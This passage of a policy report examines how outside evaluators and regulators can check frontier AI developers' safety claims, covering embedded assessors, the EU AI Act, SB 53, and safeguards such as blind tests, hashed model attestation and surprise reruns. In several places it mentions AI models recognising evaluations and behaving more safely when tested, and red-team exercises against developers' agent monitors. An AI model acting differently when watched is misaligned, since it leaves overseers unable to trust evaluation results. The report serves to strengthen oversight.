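The agreements differ in purpose as well as scope. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on the company.

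Transluce has published the most detailed terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

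All the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. OpenAI cannot redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, but it can redact the supporting evidence.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken remark published as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of a report if no other evidence supports it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

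Transluce faces a stricter publishing limit for models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one of them but is not allowed to publish results about any, so its public report would omit a serious problem found only in those models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Pentagon's independent test office similarly reports directly to the Defense Secretary, but it also reports to Congress.

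Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

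The criticism about the promise is well founded, but narrow access can still be useful for answering a narrow question. METR does not need every internal message to search one training run for misbehaviour, though someone investigating whether managers ignored warnings probably would need them all.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, both test frontier models. They can draw on classified knowledge, so they can test for abilities that private evaluators may find hard to assess safely, such as those relevant to weapons. OpenAI gave early versions of o3 to outside assessors in 2025 and named both organizations among those it worked with. The UK institute also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

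Both governments set up their institutes without legal power to demand a model. A developer could refuse, or offer a version with its safeguards switched on when the institute wanted them off. Refusing might damage its reputation or its relations with the government, but it would not in itself be an offence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but does not give either institute a right to test.

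Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the main legal duties.

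| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers of the riskiest models must test them using "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it |
| Outside evaluation | The code requires it, with exceptions | Large developers must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
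| Misleading statements | Fines for giving the regulator "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" on request | No "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" |
| Whistleblowers | EU protections cover people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors' staff | Protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
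| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 |

Neither law requires an outside test before every release. The EU code excuses a developer from one if its model is similar to a model already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In California, a large developer could apparently comply by disclosing that no third party was involved.

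California's rule on misleading statements is the broader of the two because it also covers what a company tells the public. It could cover a literally true claim that omits an important condition, which is how most of the tests in the earlier cases misled people. For example, a developer might say that its model had failed a biological weapons test without mentioning that the elicitation had been deliberately weak. But the rule exempts statements "made in good faith" that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also applies to catastrophic risk rather than quality, so Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on a chatbot leaderboard would probably fall outside it.

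A developer with a hypothetical turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million (3% of turnover) in the EU, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. The California figure is less than half of what Cruise paid in fines over its account of one crash. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might deter a developer more than California's penalty would.

The California law's definition of a protected employee may also exclude embedded assessors, because they work for another organisation. An assessor who broke a confidentiality agreement to report wrongdoing might therefore not be protected. OpenAI's own employees have a clearer way to report, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* confirms that they may go to government agencies, including California's attorney general, and prohibits retaliation.

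New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and making false statements counts as a violation.

The federal government opposes state laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal those laws; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

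### Is voluntary access independent?

Voluntary access has been quick. METR's team was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, while the RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Voluntary access can also be deep. In two three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A regulator might struggle to write rules for such work while methods are still changing. Rules written too early could produce the "hollow testing" that GAO described in weapons programmes.

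Access is of little use to evaluators who lack expertise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Few organisations have this expertise, and several of those that do already work with the developers.

The opposing argument is that a company can withdraw whatever it has volunteered. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish.

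Gyges also doubted that METR's staff were personally independent of AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's refusal of company money does not address this objection, or the risk of METR softening a report to keep its access.

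METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning several times, which is evidence that it doesn't merely approve what the company writes. But in both of its autumn reviews of the August risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could tolerate the criticism without changing its plans. A developer would find it much harder to accept a finding of high risk shortly before an important release, and nobody yet knows whether it would do so and renew METR's access.

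A legal right of access would remove the threat of exclusion, but it would not guarantee a good evaluation. The bodies that certified the Grenfell cladding had official recognition and still relied on what manufacturers told them.

### Proposals for AI auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits of frontier developers to become routine. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. It would grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term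 goal for the most advanced.

Such a scale would help because "embedded assessment" currently covers both Transluce's six weeks with selected tests and METR's much wider access to Anthropic. A buyer or regulator could see how much checking supported a favourable conclusion. However, a level describes how thorough the audit was, and a thorough auditor can still misjudge the evidence. The highest level may also be unachievable for now, since nobody has shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls its own records.

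The AI Evaluator Forum's more modest proposal is AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare the terms at different companies and notice when a developer tightened them.

Standards alone would leave evaluators dependent on developers for access, and in some cases for money. Anthropic's proposal for pooled or government funding would address the financial dependence, but a developer could still refuse access to an evaluator funded this way. To prevent that, a law would have to require access or give someone other than the developer the right to choose the evaluator.

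## Safeguards for safety demonstrations made to regulators

### Independent payment and assignment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to change this system for a random sample of about half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

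The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

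Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives and not just better auditors.

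Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that. With the most extreme readings capped, the drop was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports led to cuts mostly at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

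The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories normally paid 24,000, which was too little to cover a proper audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated total costs at $1,300 per factory and benefits at $7,300. They introduced the changes together, so it is unknown how much random assignment would achieve without the surprise checks. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run cleanly for the day. Over a longer period, the auditors and the colleges might also have started to collude.

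This is the best evidence available for a safeguard against the problem at Grenfell Tower, where manufacturers paid the companies that tested their products. But 34 to 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works, and for fields like that the researchers suggested assignments of more than one year.

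A developer could get around central payment by offering the evaluator other work or offering jobs to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry, in either direction.

### Blind testing

In a double-blind test, neither the participants nor the people running it know the right answer. Sham bomb detectors show why this matters. Each was a plastic handle with a freely swinging aerial, based on a novelty golf-ball finder. James McCormick sold more than 7,000 of them to Iraq and other buyers. A British jury found that he knew they did not work, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of ten years (Hone, 2013, *R -v- James McCormick*).

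Bribes and demonstrations both helped to sell the detectors. BBC's *The story of the fake bomb detectors* quotes a police investigator saying that sellers rigged their demonstrations and publicly humiliated sceptics. A demonstration could also succeed without deliberate cheating, because an operator who knows where the explosive is may unconsciously tilt the handle towards it.

In 2011, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís tested a similar device for a Mexican court (*Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, 2013). A soldier hid more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets in one of eight identical boxes, spaced about six metres apart in a disused ballroom. A second soldier searched for them with the detector. Both soldiers were trained operators and had signed a statement beforehand that the conditions were suitable.

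When the operator could see which box held the sample, he found it all four times. The experimenters then chose the box by coin toss and kept the two soldiers apart. Under these conditions, the operators found the sample in three of 20 searches, while guessing would find it in 2.5 on average. Someone guessing would find it three or more times in 46% of such tests.

The soldiers swapped roles after every five searches because they were tired, so they learned the running score and the test was not perfectly blind. This probably did not affect the result, because new coin tosses chose the box each time. As the failures mounted, the operators blamed fatigue, stairs and a smell of marijuana on an envelope. Their signed statement and the four early successes made those excuses hard to accept.

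Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found the same pattern when it tested a device that supposedly detected hidden people, even though a senior manager from the manufacturer operated the device. Sandia also tested a bomb detector called the MOLE. NIJ's *Double Blind Field Evaluation MOLE Programmable Detection System* summarises the results.

| Device | Operator knew the answer | Blind trials | Expected from guessing |
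|---|---|---|---|
| GT200 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |
| "Human presence detector" | 10 of 10 | 6 of 25 | 5 |
| MOLE | All correct | 6 of 20 | 5 |

In a Thai government test, the GT200 detector found explosives in 20% of cases, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010).

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator can keep the questions from the developer and hide from the graders which model wrote each answer. Both are easy, but keeping the model from recognising the test is much harder, judging by the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer might also recognise the evaluator's account and give it a more cautious version of the model. The evaluator can make this difficult by sending some questions through ordinary customer accounts.

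Sellers can also try to prevent blind tests. The Mexican army turned down an earlier offer of a scientific trial, saying its purchase contract did not allow one. A regulator should not accept contract terms that restrict testing.

### Registration of every planned run

Registration means filing a plan before a test begins that states the number of runs, the pass mark and the rules for discarding data. It is meant to stop developers from running many tests and reporting only the best result, as Meta could with its 27 private chatbot variants.

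*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* suggests how to stop anyone from changing the plan later. The 2026 paper concerns public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. Before the assessment, the agency signs a public list of hashes for the approved model, instructions and marking criteria. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The agency stores the list in a public log, and an outside body checks that the system matches the list. A regulator could register an evaluation plan in the same way without publishing its contents.

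The argument for registering AI evaluations rests more on statistics than on experience, since the best of several results tends to overstate how well a system performs. A developer could get around the rule by rehearsing in private and registering only a test it expects to pass. Rehearsal helps less if the evaluator keeps the questions secret. When the developer runs the tests itself, an auditor could check its computing records for unregistered runs.

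Registering every exploratory test would burden developers and might discourage useful work. A reasonable compromise is to require full plans only for tests that the developer intends to show a regulator, along with a count of earlier attempts at the same test.

### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

Kingspan used a fire test of its old foam to sell a new one, and Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of a version it had not released. Sellers of the sham detectors instead escaped bad results by changing the product's name. After the MOLE failed its blind trial, the manufacturers withdrew it, and a detector just like it soon went on sale as the GT200, according to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013). A regulator therefore needs to know whether a favourable result belongs to the product on sale and whether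 that product has been tested before under another name.

The simplest safeguard is a signed statement that the version tested is identical to the version released, which Arena already requires for some leaderboard scores. A false statement would at least be easier to punish than a vague announcement.

Technical proof would rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a record of the software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes one such scheme, in which the developer uploads an encrypted model and the evaluator uploads an encrypted test. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and test to the result. When a customer later uses the model, the environment checks the model's hash again and stops if it does not match.

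The scheme keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the questions secret from the developer. But it releases only one overall result, so a reviewer cannot check individual answers for mistakes. If the scheme tests a compressed copy of the model, the developer still has to show that the copy behaves like the full version.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated in June 2025 that this kind of matching was one to four years from being feasible, and said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) says that commercial use would need key-management systems that do not yet exist for AI, and that the method offers no protection if the developer controls the whole verification process. Until matching is feasible, evaluators can send the same prompts to the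 tested and deployed models and compare the answers, which would reveal large differences but might miss small ones.

The hash has to cover the model's instructions, tools and safety filters as well as the model itself, because a developer could change those and leave the model alone. AI companies change their products often, and each change would break the match. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

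### Disclosure of help and dropped data

Celotex's hidden boards, the coaching of pilots in the Boeing simulator and the sensor data that TRW left out would all have been harmless, or much less harmful, if the people relying on the results had known about them. A regulator could require the developer to answer a fixed set of questions:

- Did anyone help the model during the test, or choose among several answers?
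- Did the model have tools, instructions or safeguards that customers will not have?
- Which runs did the developer stop, repeat or leave out, and why?
- Did anyone involved see the questions beforehand?

Answering specific questions takes a developer little work because it already has the information. Such questions also make it hard for a company to say later that it misunderstood what the regulator wanted, as some Cruise employees did. A dishonest developer can still lie, so the regulator needs a way to check the answers against the records.

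Honest answers can also be hard to find in a long report, as with Boeing's account of the faults in its sensor. To prevent this, the regulator could require the summary to include any fact that might reverse the conclusion.

### Raw data and a parallel assessment

Access to the raw data lets a second team look for what the first left out. In an AI evaluation, the raw data includes every prompt and answer, the model's written reasoning, the grades and the records of failed runs. After the Bradley tests, James Burton recommended both access to raw data and a parallel assessment. The dispute over TRW's software shows the danger of going without them.

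METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and the separate verdicts on the Sergeant York suggest that a second analysis can be worth paying for. The regulator should receive both assessments, because a single agreed version could hide disagreements between them.

The main expense is skilled labour. A large evaluation can produce more text than any team could read, so reviewers would have to sample it or use another AI model to search it, and that model might miss the same things as the original grader. A developer could also delay handing over its data. A deadline would help, as would a rule that late evidence does not count in the developer's favour.

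### Surprise reruns

In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone might repeat any of their measurements but not which ones. A regulator could do the same with AI results. Suppose that a developer reports 100 results and has altered five of them. If the regulator reruns 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered result is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

The regulator would need 45 reruns to raise the chance of detection to 95%. If the developer had altered only one result, 20 reruns would have a 20% chance of finding it. Random reruns are therefore good at catching widespread falsification but poor at catching a single hidden failure. If the pass mark allows no failures, a developer may need to hide only one.

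The developer has to hand over all its results, or their hashes, before it learns which ones the regulator will check. Otherwise, it could correct only the chosen results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this "commit-and-sample" method to AI systems and notes that people have long used it to audit computing work done by others.

AI models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer is not by itself evidence of cheating. The developer should save the settings needed to reproduce each answer exactly. Where that is impossible, the regulator should repeat each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

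### Checks in real use

The most direct check on whether an AI model behaves better when it recognises an evaluation is to compare its rate of misbehaviour in tests with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. This is the equivalent of the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

Ordinary use doesn't reveal faults unless someone keeps records. The sham detectors were used at Iraqi checkpoints for years. ASIS's *Detecting a Fake* (2013) quotes an investigator as saying that users expected some false alarms from any detector. After a bombing, people looked after the injured and searched for the culprit, and did not necessarily ask why the detector had missed the bomb. An Iraqi general later told the BBC that the weather, or the way the police used the devices, might be to blame.

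Reading customers' conversations invades their privacy, so an auditor might see only conversations stripped of personal details, or only the results of an automated search. The developer usually controls these records and could leave some out. Serious misuse may also be too rare to show up in a sample. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including a case.

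### Whistleblower protection

Some deception, like the coaching in the Boeing simulator, leaves no trace in the records that an auditor sees. ASIS reports that someone inside McCormick's company wrote to the British authorities to say the detectors were probably useless. Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam* traces the police investigation to frequent reports from British and American personnel in Iraq. Both accounts may be right, and they suggest that a regulator should accept reports from users as well as employees.

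Whistleblower protection should also cover contractors and embedded assessors, whom California's law may leave out, and should override confidentiality agreements when someone reports to a regulator. Investigating mistaken or self-interested complaints takes time, and the lawsuit against TRW shows how hard such complaints can be to resolve. A company can reduce the risk of exposure by letting very few people know how the whole demonstration was run, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers and makes each one easier to identify.

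### Penalties for misleading omission

Proving that a seller knew a claim was false can be hard even when the product is absurd. The US Justice Department prosecuted the makers of an earlier version of the sham detector in 1996, and expert witnesses explained that the device was junk. The jury acquitted them because it was not convinced the makers knew it was junk, according to WUWM's *In Iraq, One Scammer Took Advantage Of The IED Epidemic* (2013), an interview with a journalist who investigated the trade.

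A regulator could avoid this problem with two levels of penalty. The lower one would apply whenever a company left out a fact it had a duty to report, whether or not it meant to mislead. The higher one, a criminal penalty, would require proof of intent. Cruise paid both kinds of fine for its reports on the San Francisco crash.

For a company that weighs only the money, a fine deters if

fine × chance of being caught > gain from misleading the regulator

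A fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a developer that would gain $50 million by releasing a model early and has a one-in-20 chance of being caught. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small for that, although a regulator could also suspend the product, as California did with Cruise's cars. Surprise reruns and whistleblower protection raise the chance of being caught, so smaller fines can work.

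Harsh penalties for honest mistakes might lead developers to test less or to overwhelm regulators with trivial disclosures. Reducing fines for developers that promptly correct their own reports would lower that risk.

### A worked example: does the model refuse dangerous requests?

Suppose a developer wants to show a regulator that its model refuses to help people make chemical weapons. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the statistics.

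The regulator chooses an evaluator from an approved list and pays it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The regulator and evaluator agree with the developer on what counts as dangerous help, the pass mark and when to repeat an interrupted run. The developer then submits a hash of the model with its instructions and safeguards. The evaluator draws 300 requests at random from a large private collection only after this submission, and registers a hash of the list. The collection includes several languages, long conversations and known tricks for getting round safeguards.

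Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. The evaluator gives the same requests to a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that knows too little chemistry to help would also appear safe. It also asks the normal version some harmless chemistry questions, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The evaluator sends the test requests through ordinary customer accounts and saves everything. In a separate set of runs, the evaluator tells the model that it is being tested. If the model refuses more often in those runs, the regulator knows that awareness of a test affects the model's behaviour. If it refuses equally often in both sets, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised the other runs as tests too.

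The graders do not know which model wrote each answer. The evaluator mixes in some answers that it knows to be dangerous, to find out how many the graders miss.

Suppose that the graders find no dangerous help in any of the 300 answers. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the graders missed one in ten of the planted answers, the limit rises to about 1.1%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator had used 30 basic requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model tended to treat all ten wordings alike, the evidence would be closer to that from 30 independent trials, and the limit would be about 10%.

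Even the 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the collection, so it doesn't cover tricks invented later. It is also a limit for single requests, and attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A pass mark of no failures in 300 trials would stop most models that fail 1% of the time, but it would also reject many that are much safer.

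| Test | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the model fails 1% of the time | Chance of passing if it fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 requests | No failures | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 requests | Up to four failures | 3% | Over 99% |

The larger test is better on both counts, and extra AI trials are usually cheap, but the regulator has to choose it in advance. A developer that fails the smaller test and then asks for the larger one is getting a second chance, and the report should make that clear.

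A good summary for the regulator could be short. It might state that the evaluator planned 300 requests but started 304, because network faults stopped four and the evaluator repeated them under the registered rule. It might also state that the model gave no dangerous help. It would give the 1% limit and the kinds of request it covers, the results of both comparisons, and the share of planted answers that the graders missed. It would also list earlier attempts at the test and any help the model received. The developer could add a reply but not edit the findings.

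After the release, the regulator would check that the hash still matched, order some surprise reruns and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

### Trade secrets, dangerous content and regulators without expertise

Developers have good reasons to protect the design of their models, and a regulator's files can leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could get a redacted report while the regulator gets the full one. Secrecy can justify limiting who sees the evidence, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from everyone outside the company. If a developer withholds something essential, the evaluator should be free to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

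Some test content is dangerous to publish. A list of successful requests for weapons advice would help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact requests. The evaluator can publish the categories, the number of requests in each and the results, and show the text only to people with security clearance. If the evaluator also publishes a hash of the list before the test, a cleared reviewer can later confirm that nobody changed it. Harmless substitutes are safer to handle, but the evaluator would have to show that models respond to them in the same way.

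Many regulators lack the staff to run such tests. In Gujarat, engineering colleges took the repeat measurements rather than the regulator. An AI regulator could similarly hire universities, government institutes or groups of specialist firms, as long as it controlled who did the work and who paid them. Brundage and colleagues also propose a programme to accredit auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

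Accreditation can fail too, as it did with Britain's cladding testers. Whoever audits the auditors would need to repeat some of their work without warning. The regulator would still need a few experts of its own, because without them it could not choose a suitable test, recognise an evasive report or decide what to do when two assessments conflict.
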